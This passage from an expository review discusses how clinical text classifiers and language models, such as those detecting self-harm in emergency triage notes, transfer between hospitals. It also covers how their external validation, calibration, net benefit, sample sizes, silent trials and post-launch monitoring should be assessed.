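A lighter form of fine-tuning freezes the model and trains only a final layer on local data. *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records* (Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a Mamba model pretrained on coded records from Stanford and moved to Columbia University's medical center in New York. It consistently did worse than the same kind of model pretrained at Columbia, and worse than ordinary models trained for each task. Columbia's records averaged 118 distinct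 events per patient per year, compared with 29 at Stanford. The study used coded records, but the limitation would apply to free-text notes too, since a new final layer can only use the information that the frozen layers pass on.

Training from scratch removes the other hospital's habits, but also loses everything useful in its examples. At Latrobe, a local model needed six years of labelled notes to match the original model's accuracy in Melbourne. A local model also learns the local annotators' mistakes and any shortcuts that local practice makes possible. Retraining may also achieve little more than recalibration, which takes much less work. In the New York study of readmissions, local fine-tuning greatly improved calibration at some hospitals but did little to improve ranking at the three larger ones.

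### Pooled and federated training

Another option is to train one model on labelled notes from several hospitals. The model then gives less weight to shortcuts that work at only one of them. But if the same phrase means different things at two hospitals, the model can't fully fit both, which was probably the case for the combined Melbourne and Latrobe model.

Pooling worked better in *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model* (Hur, Kwak and colleagues, 2026), which used seven public datasets, mostly from intensive care, from the United States, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Austria. Software turned each recorded event, such as a laboratory test, into a line of text, and the 8-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen3 translated the Dutch and German words into English. A text-based prediction model called ReMed then estimated outcomes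 such as death, length of stay and kidney injury.

ReMed's average AUROC rose from 0.776 when the researchers trained it separately on each dataset to 0.788 when they trained it on all seven together. The gain on each dataset was between 0.005 and 0.016. For a model that used 48 variables matched by hand across the datasets, pooling lowered the average from 0.780 to 0.774. Text may therefore be a better basis for pooling than a short list of shared variables, though the differences are small. The text came from structured tables, not from nurses' or doctors' notes, which vary much more. Every dataset used for testing had also contributed training data, so these results don't show whether pooling would help at a hospital outside the pool.

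Hur and colleagues also moved models to a new dataset and fine-tuned them on 10% of its training data. On average, the text model ReMed then did about as well as the hand-matched model, without anyone having to match variables first.

Pooling notes requires hospitals to share them, which many can't do. In federated training, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own labelled notes and sends only the updated weights to a coordinator. The coordinator averages the weights, usually in proportion to each hospital's number of notes, and sends the result back for another round. Hospitals don't have to share their notes, but each still has to label its own, and averaging doesn't reconcile different definitions of self-harm. With proportional averaging, a hospital with 80,000 notes also counts sixteen times as much as one with 5,000, so the shared model may suit the smaller hospital little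 better than the larger one's own model would.

A model's weights can also retain fragments of patients' text, so researchers hesitate to publish models trained on real notes. To address this, Frydman-Gani, Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection*, trained a model on invented text. They started with Spanish notes from a psychiatric hospital in Manizales, Colombia, in which clinicians had marked phrases that expressed symptoms and other psychiatric concepts. They had Llama 3 70B write invented sentences around those phrases, then fine-tuned Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, on those sentences. Its F1 score on real notes, averaged over 109 concepts, was 0.79, compared with 0.86 for the same model fine-tuned on real notes. Many of the invented sentences mentioned symptoms that the researchers had not requested, and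 the score was only 0.49 until a rule-based program labelled those as well.

### Extracting the evidence first

Chen and colleagues tried to avoid local training by rewriting each triage note in more standard language before passing it to a classifier. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and ran it on their institution's own hardware so the notes never had to go to an outside company.

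In the first stage, the language model labels every note "yes", "no" or "unsure" for whether it may concern self-harm. It does this three times, and notes with a majority label of "yes" or "unsure" go on to the next stage. Across the three hospitals, this screen kept 97–98% of the self-harm cases and removed about 94–95% of all notes.

In the second stage, the model looks for five kinds of evidence, such as the method and the intent. For each, it quotes the note, explains its reasoning and assigns a label. It then writes a summary. It repeats this five times per note.

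The third stage is a logistic regression. Its inputs are the words of the original note, a vector of 384 numbers that represents the note's meaning, and the words the language model quoted or wrote about the method and in its summary. The researchers trained it on a quarter of their Melbourne development data (79,268 notes before screening, with 1,082 cases). They set the threshold at 0.614 using the same data and did not change it for the other hospitals.

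The language model's explanations improved the classifier more than its quotations did. On Melbourne notes set aside for choosing the inputs, a logistic regression on the note alone had an AUPRC of 0.859. Adding the quoted evidence for all the indicators raised it to 0.879, and adding the explanations instead raised it to 0.897. One plausible reason is that nurses describe an overdose in many ways, while the language model tends to use the same few words. If so, the explanations would also make the classifier less dependent on local phrasing.

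| | Melbourne, 2012–2017 | Melbourne, 2018–2022 | Latrobe, 2012–2017 | Latrobe, 2018–2022 | Sunshine, 2019–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUPRC | 0.887 | 0.881 | 0.884 | 0.879 | 0.816 |
| PPV | 0.840 | 0.853 | 0.813 | 0.801 | 0.710 |
| Sensitivity | 0.815 | 0.800 | 0.838 | 0.836 | 0.846 |

At Latrobe, the system ranked notes as well as it did in Melbourne, without any local training. It did worse at Sunshine Hospital, which serves Melbourne's diverse western suburbs. To see whether local data would help, the researchers retrained the third stage on a fifth of Sunshine's notes (60,907, with 644 cases) and tested it on the rest.

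AUPRC rose only from 0.816 to 0.824, a difference well within the margin of error. PPV rose from 0.710 to 0.805, but sensitivity fell from 0.846 to 0.771. Over the 243,628 test notes, false alarms fell from about 890 to about 480, while missed cases rose from about 400 to about 590. Sunshine's data had mostly shifted the balance between false alarms and missed cases, which a new threshold could have done with far fewer labels. This balance matters for counting cases, since the imported version flagged 19% more notes than there were cases and the local version flagged 4% fewer.

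Chen and colleagues treat the locally trained version as an upper bound, although it isn't quite one because it was trained on 40% fewer cases than the Melbourne version. Still, if training on Sunshine's own notes doesn't produce a clearly better model, much of the shortfall there probably comes from the notes or their labels rather than from moving the model to a new hospital.

Correcting for prevalence would have done little at Sunshine, because 21% of the notes that passed the screen there were true cases, compared with 22–23% in Melbourne. The model's predicted probabilities were still inaccurate at every hospital, and worst at Sunshine. A Platt correction fitted to Melbourne's notes worked reasonably well at Latrobe but less well at Sunshine, while isotonic regression fitted to each hospital's own notes improved the probabilities everywhere. The researchers did not build either correction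 into the final system.

The screen could greatly reduce the labelling needed for such local corrections. At Sunshine, finding 100 cases would take a random sample of about 9,400 notes, or about 470 notes that had passed the screen. At the Melbourne annotators' pace, labelling the screened notes would take less than ten hours, instead of almost 190 for the random sample. The screened sample would not include the cases that the screen discarded, which were about 2% of all cases at Sunshine.

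The AUPRC at Latrobe was 0.88, compared with 0.78 for Rozova and colleagues' earlier classifier, and the differences between the tests seem too small to explain the gap. Both studies used notes from the same hospital, labelled by the same research group, and kept a threshold set in Melbourne. The numbers of notes suggest that both also left out children under nine. However, the 0.78 is for all of Latrobe's notes from 2012 to 2021, whereas Chen and colleagues held back a fifth of the notes from 2012–2017 and continued into 2022. Per 100,000 Latrobe notes, the newer system would miss about 275 cases and raise about 330 false alarms, compared with 459 and 507 for the earlier one.

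The newer study allows a fairer comparison, because the researchers trained several models on the same quarter of the Melbourne data. On later Melbourne notes, a version of the earlier gradient boosting classifier had an AUPRC of 0.836, compared with 0.881 for the three-stage system. ClinicalBERT, a small language model pretrained on hospital notes and fine-tuned on the triage notes alone, reached 0.856 at Latrobe. So most of the improvement at Latrobe may come from using a pretrained language model, and less from extracting evidence. At Sunshine, ClinicalBERT reached only 0.737, and the three stages made a bigger difference.

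The system needs only about two minutes a day on one specialised processor to handle all of Royal Melbourne's triage notes. All three hospitals are in Victoria, so it is unknown whether the system would work as well outside the state. The researchers also tested it only on past records and with one language model.

### Whether general language models remove the problem

The three-stage system still needed labelled notes from Melbourne for its last step. A general language model that follows written instructions might not need any, and its training text already includes many ways of describing an illness, which does seem to help. In Pakistan, GPT-3.5 scored 3–17% higher on the local notes than on the public ones without any local training, while the smaller medical models did much worse on the local notes. The two sets may not be equally hard, so this result alone doesn't show that changing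 hospitals has no effect on GPT-3.5.

The broadest test is *Hazard-aware adaptations bridge the generalization gap in large language models* (2025), which used a language model to extract patients' smoking history from notes at more than 100 sites of the US Veterans Affairs (VA) health system. The researchers looked at the model's errors, rewrote the prompt to prevent them, and tested it on VA notes and on the intensive care notes in MIMIC-III. The rewritten prompt transferred better than a plain one, with an average F1 of 0.86 on the VA notes and 0.85 on MIMIC-III.

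The errors behind those averages differed. The researchers reviewed 2,955 notes and outputs and found more mistakes caused by template text in the VA notes, because those notes contain more of it. More troublesome errors arose when the task's rules conflicted with the model's usual behaviour. These were more common at the institution whose notes had not been used to adapt the prompt, even though the difficult passages were about equally common at both. A prompt adapted to one hospital can therefore be partly specific to that hospital, as a trained classifier can.

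The system could be useful despite such errors. Among veterans who later developed lung cancer, it identified 59% as eligible for screening, compared with 8% for the VA's current tools.

Frydman-Gani and colleagues tested 11 open models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Mistral and Aya families on the psychiatric notes from Colombia. The models did poorly with instructions alone, with average F1 scores between 0.20 and 0.60. When the prompt included a few examples, the best average was 0.74. An older rule-based program built from the same hospital's notes scored 0.85. After fine-tuning on 1,477 of those notes, the models scored 0.75–0.86.

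The researchers then tested the fine-tuned models at a second Colombian hospital, where their scores fell by 0.02 to 0.16. Larger models generally lost less. All the models still did better there than they had with instructions alone, so for this task labels from another hospital were more useful than no labels. *Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similarly modest loss. A 24-billion-parameter version of Mistral, fine-tuned on records from a sleep clinic in Bern, had an average F1 of 0.92 there and 0.88 on American discharge summaries.

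A model can do well on average but poorly on the symptom that matters most. In *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients* (2026), language models did well overall on different sets of notes, but all the models tested had lower sensitivity for suicidal ideation in one set than in the notes of patients with nerve stimulators. Llama 3.3 70B had a sensitivity of 1.00 in the stimulator patients' notes and 0.80 in the other set.

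General models help much less with prediction. *Reasoning language models for more transparent prediction of suicide risk* (McCoy and Perlis, 2025) tested models on the discharge notes of 1,995 patients who later died by suicide or accident and of five matched patients for each. None of the patients had been on a locked psychiatric unit. The c-statistic, a counterpart of AUROC for outcomes that occur over time, measured how well each model ranked patients by risk. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which writes out its reasoning before answering, scored 0.64. Llama 3.1 8B, the model it was built from, also scored 0.64 without the reasoning, and the much larger GPT-4o scored 0.67.

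The matching makes these scores somewhat worse than they would be in ordinary use, because the models couldn't use differences in age, sex or general illness to make predictions. McCoy and Perlis still judge neither the reasoning model nor GPT-4o good enough for clinical use. Nobody had trained the models on these hospitals' notes, so local habits learned elsewhere can't be the main reason for the weak scores. More likely, the notes contained too little information to predict later events.

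All of these models are older or smaller than the best available in late 2026. Published tests go out of date quickly. *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (2026) tested 46 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Llama and Qwen. It cites an earlier study whose average F1 of about 0.42 came from a single model that is now outdated. Current models would probably beat many of the extraction scores above. But hospitals that keep their notes on their own computers often have to use smaller models, which will probably still lag somewhat behind the best available.

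Even a better model needs to be given the hospital's definition of a case. Under the annotation rules for the three Australian hospitals, an overdose of alcohol or other drugs is classed separately from self-harm if the patient scores below 9 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness. No model could infer that rule from the notes alone. With a general language model, a hospital can write the rule into the prompt instead of relabelling thousands of notes. It then has to check that the model follows the rule, particularly if the rule differs from how the model would otherwise classify cases.

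Each hospital also has to set its own threshold, even for a model that only answers yes or no. Given the same instructions and notes in Colombia, Aya 8B found 89% of the psychiatric concepts, but only 13% of its positive answers were correct, while Mistral NeMo found 53%, and 49% of its positive answers were correct. Each model in effect had its own threshold, which nobody had chosen. Changing the prompt can shift this threshold, but *Detection of Self-Harm in Electronic Mental Health Records* (2026), which ran Gemma 3 27B and several other models inside an English mental health trust, found that the best prompt varied substantially between models. A hospital that replaces its language model therefore has to test its prompt again on its own labelled notes.

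## What validation at other hospitals must show

Testing a model on labelled notes from a new hospital gives good evidence only if the test matches how the hospital would use the model. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, divide an external validation into five steps: getting suitable data, running the model on it, measuring the model's accuracy, measuring its usefulness for decisions, and reporting the results clearly. They regard these steps as the minimum for any clinical prediction model, whether a regression equation or a neural network. The steps need some adjustments for text classifiers, mainly because the labels usually come from the same notes that the model reads.

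### Testing the model as delivered

Researchers should freeze everything that can affect a flag before they see any of the new hospital's labels. This includes the weights, the threshold, the text-cleaning rules and, for a language model, the version and the prompt. If they adjust any of these using the test notes, they will have tested a different model from the one being offered.

Testing a model at another hospital with its original threshold can expose a failure that resetting the threshold would hide. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) developed models on structured records from a South Korean hospital and tested them, with the same thresholds, on intensive care patients in Boston (*Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*). One gradient boosting model's specificity was 80% in Korea but 17% in Boston, where it flagged more than four in five of the patients who did not develop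 kidney injury. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.69. Resetting the threshold on the Boston data would have produced a higher specificity, but a hospital that installed the model as delivered would have had a specificity of 17%.

The test hospitals should differ from the development hospital in known ways. Testing at a similar hospital shows whether the original result can be repeated, but researchers need a different kind of hospital to find out whether the model transfers. Latrobe differed from Royal Melbourne in location, length of notes and mental health staffing all at once, which is one reason nobody can say for certain why the self-harm classifier did worse there. Adding a regional hospital with short notes, or a city hospital without a mental health team, would help separate the causes.

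The test notes must also describe the kind of patients the model is meant for. Lee and colleagues needed at least 72 hours of records before each kidney injury, so they left out patients whose injury came early in their stay. Only 4.9% of the remaining Boston patients had an injury, although more than half of intensive care patients normally develop one. The results therefore don't show how the models would perform in a typical intensive care unit.

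Annotators should apply the original written definition without seeing the model's scores. PROBAST, a tool for finding bias in studies of prediction models, includes a question about whether researchers determined the outcome without knowing the predictors. This is impossible for a note classifier, because the note is the predictor and the annotator has to read it. The annotators in the study by Rozova and colleagues came as close to blinding as possible, since they saw only the text of each note, not the patient's age or other details.

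Labels made this way also miss self-harm that the triage note doesn't record. If a patient tells the triage nurse that she fell, then tells a psychiatrist two hours later that she jumped, the annotator labels the triage note negative and the model is scored as correct for not flagging it. A sensitivity of 0.79 therefore means that the model flagged 79% of the notes that record self-harm, not 79% of the patients who harmed themselves. Measuring the difference would require checking a sample of notes against the full hospital record.

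### Measuring accuracy

The results should cover ranking, calibration, errors at the threshold, important groups of patients and changes over time. If a self-harm classifier produces flags, researchers should report the errors at its threshold, because it has already split patients into two groups and staff will face those errors. Riley and colleagues consider sensitivity and specificity less relevant for prediction models, because both require forcing the probabilities into "high" and "low", which is reasonable for a model that gives a doctor and patient a risk of 12%.

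For calibration, Riley and colleagues recommend a smooth curve of observed against predicted risk. Many researchers instead sort patients into ten equal groups and plot one point per group, which can hide serious errors. Riley and colleagues give the example of a model that predicted death within 30 days of a heart attack. Nine of the ten groups had predicted risks below 20%, and the tenth averaged about 40%. The ten points looked fine, but the curve showed that the model overestimated risk for patients with predictions above 20%, especially those with the highest predictions.

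Ten groups would be even less informative for self-harm. Fewer than 3% of Melbourne's notes scored above 0.1, so the top group would mix nearly every note that matters with many more that scored close to zero.

Single-number summaries of calibration can also mislead. The heart attack model predicted almost the right number of deaths overall (the ratio of observed to expected was 1.01), but its calibration slope was 0.72, below the ideal of 1, which means its predictions were too extreme. A breast cancer model had a slope of 1.10, close to the ideal, but there were 27% more recurrences than it predicted.

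A model's average predicted risk can be close to the actual rate even when its predictions are badly wrong for particular groups of patients. Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025), in *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, exchanged models among three Dutch hospitals. The models used structured data to predict whether a patient would die or return to intensive care within a week of leaving it. At Amsterdam's university hospital, a model from Maasstad Hospital in Rotterdam predicted an average risk of 6.8%, not far from the actual 5.9%. But it predicted 6.0% for heart surgery patients, whose actual rate was 2.2%, and 7.6% for everyone else, whose actual rate was 9.2%. Maasstad doesn't perform heart surgery, so its model was trained without such patients.

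The hospital should also decide in advance what result would be good enough. Van Calster and colleagues criticise researchers who declare a model "validated" because its AUROC exceeds 0.7 or 0.8, or because the new confidence interval includes the original estimate. A small study easily meets the second criterion because its interval is wide. The hospital could more usefully set a minimum sensitivity and a maximum number of false alarms a day, based on what the staff can handle.

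### Net benefit

Sensitivity and PPV often move in opposite directions, and neither shows which of two models is the better choice. Net benefit does, because it weighs false alarms against cases found. Per note, it is

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here TP is the number of cases found, FP the number of false alarms, n the number of notes and t the threshold. At a threshold of 0.32, the weight t/(1 − t) is 0.47, so about two false alarms cancel out one case found.

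At Sunshine Hospital, for example, the three-stage system trained in Melbourne and the version trained on Sunshine's own notes were tested on the same 243,628 notes. The Melbourne version missed about 190 fewer cases but raised about 410 more false alarms. Neither AUPRC nor PPV is enough to determine which version is better, because that depends on how many extra false alarms staff would accept to find one more case. The Melbourne version has the higher net benefit if they would accept more than about two, and the local version does if they would accept only one.

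Net benefit can also be used to compare a model with having no model. Flagging nobody has a net benefit of zero. Flagging everybody finds every case but raises a false alarm for every other patient, so with a prevalence of π its net benefit is π − (1 − π) × t/(1 − t). For self-harm at a threshold of 0.32 that is about −0.45, so almost any sensible classifier does better. Flagging everybody is harder to beat when the condition is common. The breast cancer model described by Riley and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.71 at five years, but at treatment thresholds below 38%, using it was no better than treating everyone.

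Raw net benefit is a poor way to compare hospitals because it rises with prevalence. Per 100,000 notes, the original self-harm classifier scores 968 in Melbourne and about 1,002 at Latrobe (1,241 − 0.47 × 507). The Latrobe score is higher only because prevalence is higher there. As a share of the maximum possible, the score falls from 69% in Melbourne to 59% at Latrobe. With its Melbourne sensitivity and specificity, the classifier would have scored about 1,205 at Latrobe, so the loss of accuracy has the same effect on net benefit as missing another 200 cases per 100,000 notes.

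Net benefit depends on the threshold, and people disagree about how many false alarms are acceptable to catch one case. Riley and colleagues recommend agreeing on a range of thresholds with clinicians and patients before the analysis, then plotting net benefit across that range. They also point out that a badly calibrated model can still be useful. The heart attack model's errors, for example, were mostly at risks above 30%, where a doctor would already treat the patient as high-risk.

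### How many notes to label

To estimate sensitivity to within a margin of m, with 95% confidence, researchers need about

number of cases = 1.96² × Se × (1 − Se) ÷ m²

For a sensitivity (Se) of 0.79 and a margin of 0.05, this gives 255 cases. At a prevalence of 1.4%, annotators must read about 18,200 notes to find them, which takes about 364 hours at the Melbourne annotators' pace.

| True cases | Margin for sensitivity | Notes to label | Hours |
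|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.08 | 7,100 | 143 |
| 200 | ±0.06 | 14,300 | 286 |
| 255 | ±0.05 | 18,200 | 364 |
| 709 | ±0.03 | 50,600 | 1,013 |

Even 255 cases may be too few to detect a moderate loss. If the true sensitivity at a new hospital were 0.73, as at Latrobe, the confidence interval from a study of that size would have only a slightly better than even chance of excluding 0.79.

PPV takes far less work to measure because it depends only on flagged notes. Annotators can label 255 flags in about five hours, enough to estimate a PPV of 0.79 to within 0.05. They would spend nearly all the other 359 hours looking for missed cases, which make up only about 0.3% of the unflagged notes. A hospital that checks only the flags, as one short of staff might, would learn nothing about the patients the model misses.

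Validation needs enough cases from each subgroup to measure the model's sensitivity in that subgroup. About 1.9% of Latrobe's emergency patients are Indigenous. If they harm themselves at the same rate as other patients, a sample of 255 cases would include about five of them, far too few to estimate sensitivity. The full ten years of Latrobe notes would contain about 100 such cases, enough to estimate it with a margin of error of about 0.08.

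Published advice on sample size for external validation used to rely on round numbers. In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) tested six published models on repeated samples from a large dataset and recommended at least 100 events, ideally 200 or more. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) consider such rules a starting point at best, because the number required also depends on the model and how its predictions are spread.

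The paper's main example is a model that predicts whether a COVID-19 patient in hospital will deteriorate, which happens to 43% of patients. It was calculated that reasonably precise estimates would require 347 patients for AUROC, 423 for the ratio of observed to expected events, and 949 for the calibration slope, of whom 408 would deteriorate. A validation study must include the largest of these numbers to estimate every measure that precisely. In simulations with only 100 patients, a perfectly calibrated model produced very different calibration curves. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk ranged from about 0 to 30%.

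Larger validation samples eventually bring little benefit. In Riley and colleagues' example, going from 949 patients to 2,137 narrowed the spread of the curves only slightly, and they doubt that the gain would justify the effort. Their method also applies to self-harm, but their examples don't carry over directly because self-harm cases are about thirty times rarer and each label requires a trained reader. A hospital that plans to act on the model's probabilities should calculate the sample size needed for calibration as well as for sensitivity.

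### Why one external hospital is not enough

Labelling more notes at one hospital gives a more precise estimate of how well the model works there. The Latrobe study had about 5,400 cases, enough to estimate sensitivity at that hospital to within about 0.01, but it couldn't show whether sensitivity would be higher or lower at a third hospital.

Researchers with labelled notes from several hospitals can use leave-one-hospital-out validation. They train a model on all the hospitals except one, test it on the one they left out, and repeat this until every hospital has been the test site. Each result estimates performance at a hospital that contributed nothing to training, provided the spelling dictionary, the choice of terms and the threshold also come from the training hospitals alone. Each round produces a slightly different model, and researchers normally train the final one on all the hospitals'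 notes, so the method tests their way of building models rather than the final model itself.

With data from enough hospitals, researchers can reserve some solely for testing. Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2025), in *Conceptual framework for prediction models of patient deterioration*, randomly assigned 208 American hospitals to training or testing. Their model predicted deterioration from patterns in nurses' record-keeping. At 94% of the test hospitals, its AUPRC was at least 0.10, the average from an earlier test that had mixed patients from all the hospitals. That percentage is surprisingly high, since one would expect a fair number of hospitals to fall below an average. AUPRC rises with prevalence and is erratic when there are few cases, so scores from single hospitals may not be comparable with a pooled score. The model scored below 0.10 at the remaining hospitals, and the researchers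 recommend testing it locally before adopting it.

A model's performance can vary widely between hospitals. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for deaths from COVID-19 that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its average AUROC was 0.77, but the 95% prediction interval, the range expected for a new group of patients, was 0.63 to 0.87. For the ratio of observed to expected deaths, the interval was 0.23 to 1.89. At a new hospital, the model might predict about four times as many deaths as occur, or only about half as many.

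An invented example shows how to calculate such an interval. Suppose researchers test a self-harm classifier at six hospitals and find a mean sensitivity of 0.78. The true sensitivities vary between hospitals with a standard deviation (SD) of 0.05, and the standard error (SE) of the mean is 0.02. The prediction interval for the next hospital is

mean ± t* × √(SD² + SE²)

Here t* comes from the t distribution with two fewer degrees of freedom than there are hospitals. For six hospitals it is 2.78, and the interval is 0.78 ± 2.78 × 0.054, or about 0.63 to 0.93. (In practice researchers usually calculate the interval on the logit scale, which keeps the limits between 0 and 1.) The usual confidence interval, about 0.74 to 0.82, describes only the average across hospitals. A hospital deciding whether to install the classifier needs the wider interval, because the classifier could miss anywhere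 from 7% to 37% of that hospital's cases.

Testing at more hospitals narrows the interval only up to a point. With 24 hospitals and the same SD, it would still run from about 0.67 to 0.89, because the hospitals themselves differ. With three hospitals, t* is 12.7 and the interval is too wide to be useful. With two, the formula gives no interval. The three-stage self-harm system has two external hospitals, Latrobe and Sunshine, so nobody can yet calculate a range for the next hospital.

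Part of the variation may come from differences between patients rather than from the model's quality. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 heart disease models whose median AUROC fell from 0.76 in development to 0.64 in external tests. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised the external figure to 0.68. About a third of the loss therefore arose because the new patients were more alike and so harder to rank.

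### General or local validity

Given such variation, some researchers question whether hospitals should look for models that work everywhere. Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020), in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, describe an imaginary hospital A with a model that predicts which patients will catch a contagious bowel infection. A trial there shows the model helps staff prevent outbreaks. The model then fails at hospital B, because A has a programme to control antibiotic use and B doesn't. Futoma and colleagues see no reason for hospital A to stop using the model. They argue that models built to work everywhere often sacrifice strong performance at one hospital for mediocre performance at many.

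Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that each hospital should test a model on its own patients before using it and repeat the test regularly. They say researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the places where the model will be used. Because patients and care differ so much between places, they would question how a model for predicting readmissions could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

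Van Calster and colleagues agree that no model is ever truly validated and that hospitals should test models locally before using them. But they conclude that researchers should do more external studies, at many hospitals, and measure how much the results vary. They object to journals requiring one external validation in every paper on a new model, because this encourages researchers to report a single favourable result.

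Local validation is necessary because even after good results at dozens of hospitals, the next one could be an exception. But it can't replace external testing. A hospital choosing among ten products can't label enough notes to test them all properly, so it needs results from elsewhere to make a shortlist. A model's failure elsewhere can also warn the hospital where it works. If hospital A ended its antibiotic programme, its model would probably fail there too, and hospital A would know this from hospital B's experience. Futoma and colleagues themselves say that hospital A should update the model if the policy changes.

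The case against general models is also much stronger for prediction than for detection. Futoma and colleagues accept that a model can work at many hospitals when the signal is strong and practice varies little between them. Detecting heart failure from a note that states the diagnosis comes close to meeting those conditions. Their examples involve outcomes that depend heavily on how a hospital treats its patients, as does the readmission model of Youssef and colleagues.

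The most serious objection to relying on local validation is the work it takes. Youssef and colleagues suggest that even small amounts of local data can help to adapt a model. That may be true when the outcome is common and the hospital records it automatically, but a month of notes at Latrobe contains about 45 cases of self-harm, and someone has to find them among more than 2,600 notes. In *Generalisability through local validation*, Mitchell, Dee and Celi raise a related concern that leaving out regions with little data may perpetuate health inequality.

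*Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, a 2026 study of intensive care, found that simpler models trained only on local data often outperformed complex ones trained elsewhere. Small units may have too few patients to benefit from local training. Dam and colleagues estimated that their readmission model required 7,300–8,800 patients, and Maasstad's intensive care unit took nearly 15 years to collect data on 10,092. The model from OLVG, a larger hospital in Amsterdam, did about as well on Maasstad's patients as Maasstad's own model (an AUROC of 0.705 compared with 0.709). It probably transferred so easily in that direction because OLVG treats heart surgery patients as well as the kinds of patients Maasstad sees.

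External results can also make a small local test more informative. In the invented example, the results from six hospitals predict the next hospital's sensitivity with a standard error of about 0.054, the same precision as labelling 59 local cases. If a small hospital labels 50 cases of its own, which takes about 71 hours, those cases alone give a margin of ±0.11. Combining them with the results from the six hospitals narrows the margin to about ±0.08, as if the hospital had labelled 109 cases. The calculation treats the spread between hospitals as known, which is optimistic with only six, and assumes that the new hospital is similar to the others. If the local result falls far outside the predicted range, the hospital should rely on its own notes and label more of them.

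Small hospitals that use the same software and serve similar populations could also share the work of labeling notes, using one definition. Alternatively, a health department could pay for a central team. The Victorian researchers in effect acted as one for Latrobe.

### Silent trials

Tests on past records can't reveal every problem that will arise in live use. A silent trial, which hides the model's output from staff, can expose more of them without affecting patients' care. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (2026) recommends a silent trial between those tests and clinical use, to check accuracy, data quality and whether the model fits into the hospital's routine.

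Timing is a likely source of trouble for a triage classifier. A database of old records contains each note in its final form, but in practice a nurse may save two words, treat the patient and finish the note 20 minutes later. A model that runs at the first save gets only those two words. Live software may also send the text in a different format, or not at all during an outage. *Artificial Intelligence in Delirium Care* (Khan and Khan, 2026) describes a delirium model that made more than 5,000 predictions in routine care. It ranked patients well, with an AUROC of 0.86, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated.

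A silent trial has to last long enough to collect enough cases. Royal Melbourne would need about three months to gather 18,200 notes, and Latrobe would need nearly seven months. A hospital with 30 emergency patients a day would need about 20 months, and its software or staff may have changed by then. Such a hospital might do better to accept a wider margin of error and draw on results from similar hospitals.

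Youssef and colleagues propose adjusting the model with the data collected during the silent period. The hospital then has to test the adjusted model on later patients, because it will look too good on the notes used to adjust it. Annotators who read notes soon after a visit may find a patient in danger whom staff missed, so the trial plan should state whom they tell.

### Trials of patient outcomes

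A model can be accurate without helping anyone if staff already know the information in its output or have nothing to offer the patients it flags. Showing that a model helps requires a trial that randomizes where or when staff see its output and compares patient outcomes. Such evidence is rare for text models. Khan and Khan cite a review of 13 studies that used notes to detect delirium in more than 450,000 patients. Only one study included external validation, and none tested its model prospectively in practice or measured patient outcomes.

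The size of these trials is a major obstacle. About 16% of patients discharged after self-harm repeat it within a year. If using a classifier lowered this to 14%, a trial would need about 5,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Royal Melbourne sees roughly 1,000–1,400 self-harm presentations a year, so it would take seven to ten years to recruit both groups. Even a fall to 14% is optimistic, because the classifier can change care only for patients whom staff would otherwise have overlooked.

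The single-hospital trial that Rozova and colleagues propose would therefore need an outcome that the flag affects more directly, such as whether the patient had a mental health assessment before leaving. If the classifier raised the share of patients assessed from 60% to 70% (invented figures), about 350 patients in each group would be enough to detect the difference, and Royal Melbourne could recruit them in under a year. An assessment helps patients only if it leads to better care, so a rise in assessments would be weaker evidence than a fall in repeated self-harm.

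If a trial randomises individual patients, nurses who see flags for half their patients may become more alert to self-harm in the other half, which would make the classifier look less effective. Switching the flags on and off by week reduces this problem, and randomising whole hospitals largely avoids it, but both require more patients.

### Monitoring after the launch

A model that passes all these tests can still become inaccurate later. Van Calster and colleagues give EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, as one example. In 2001 it predicted that 5.6% of patients in Great Britain and Ireland would die in hospital, and 4.1% did. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, but only 2.8% died. Its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no clear decline, so a hospital that monitored only how well the model ranked patients by risk would not have noticed the growing error.

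Reading the flagged notes is the quickest way to check the self-harm classifier. Latrobe would have about 140 of them each quarter, which an annotator could label in less than three hours. This check would probably have revealed the drop in PPV that began in 2017, but not the fall in sensitivity from late 2020, because the missed cases were among the unflagged notes. Latrobe has nearly 8,000 unflagged notes each quarter, and reading them would take almost 160 hours.

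A hospital can use changes in vocabulary as a warning that a model's accuracy may have changed, without first labeling any notes. In Melbourne, the difference in vocabulary between new notes and the training notes increased sharply in early 2020, at about the time sensitivity dipped. At Latrobe, the difference was large in all ten years, so an alarm based on its size would have sounded constantly. A hospital would have to look for sudden changes from its own usual level, then label a sample of notes to find out whether accuracy had changed.

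When a prediction model helps staff prevent events, monitoring can make it appear to overestimate risk. Suppose it gives 100 patients a 30% risk of some event, and staff respond with extra care that prevents half the events. Fifteen patients have the event instead of 30, so the predicted risk appears twice as high as it should be. If the hospital recalibrates the model, similar patients will get a risk of 15%, may fall below the threshold for extra care and may lose the care that protected them. Van Calster and colleagues point out that nobody can observe what would have happened without the treatment. Hospitals can partly address this by recording what staff did after each flag and taking it into account before changing the model.

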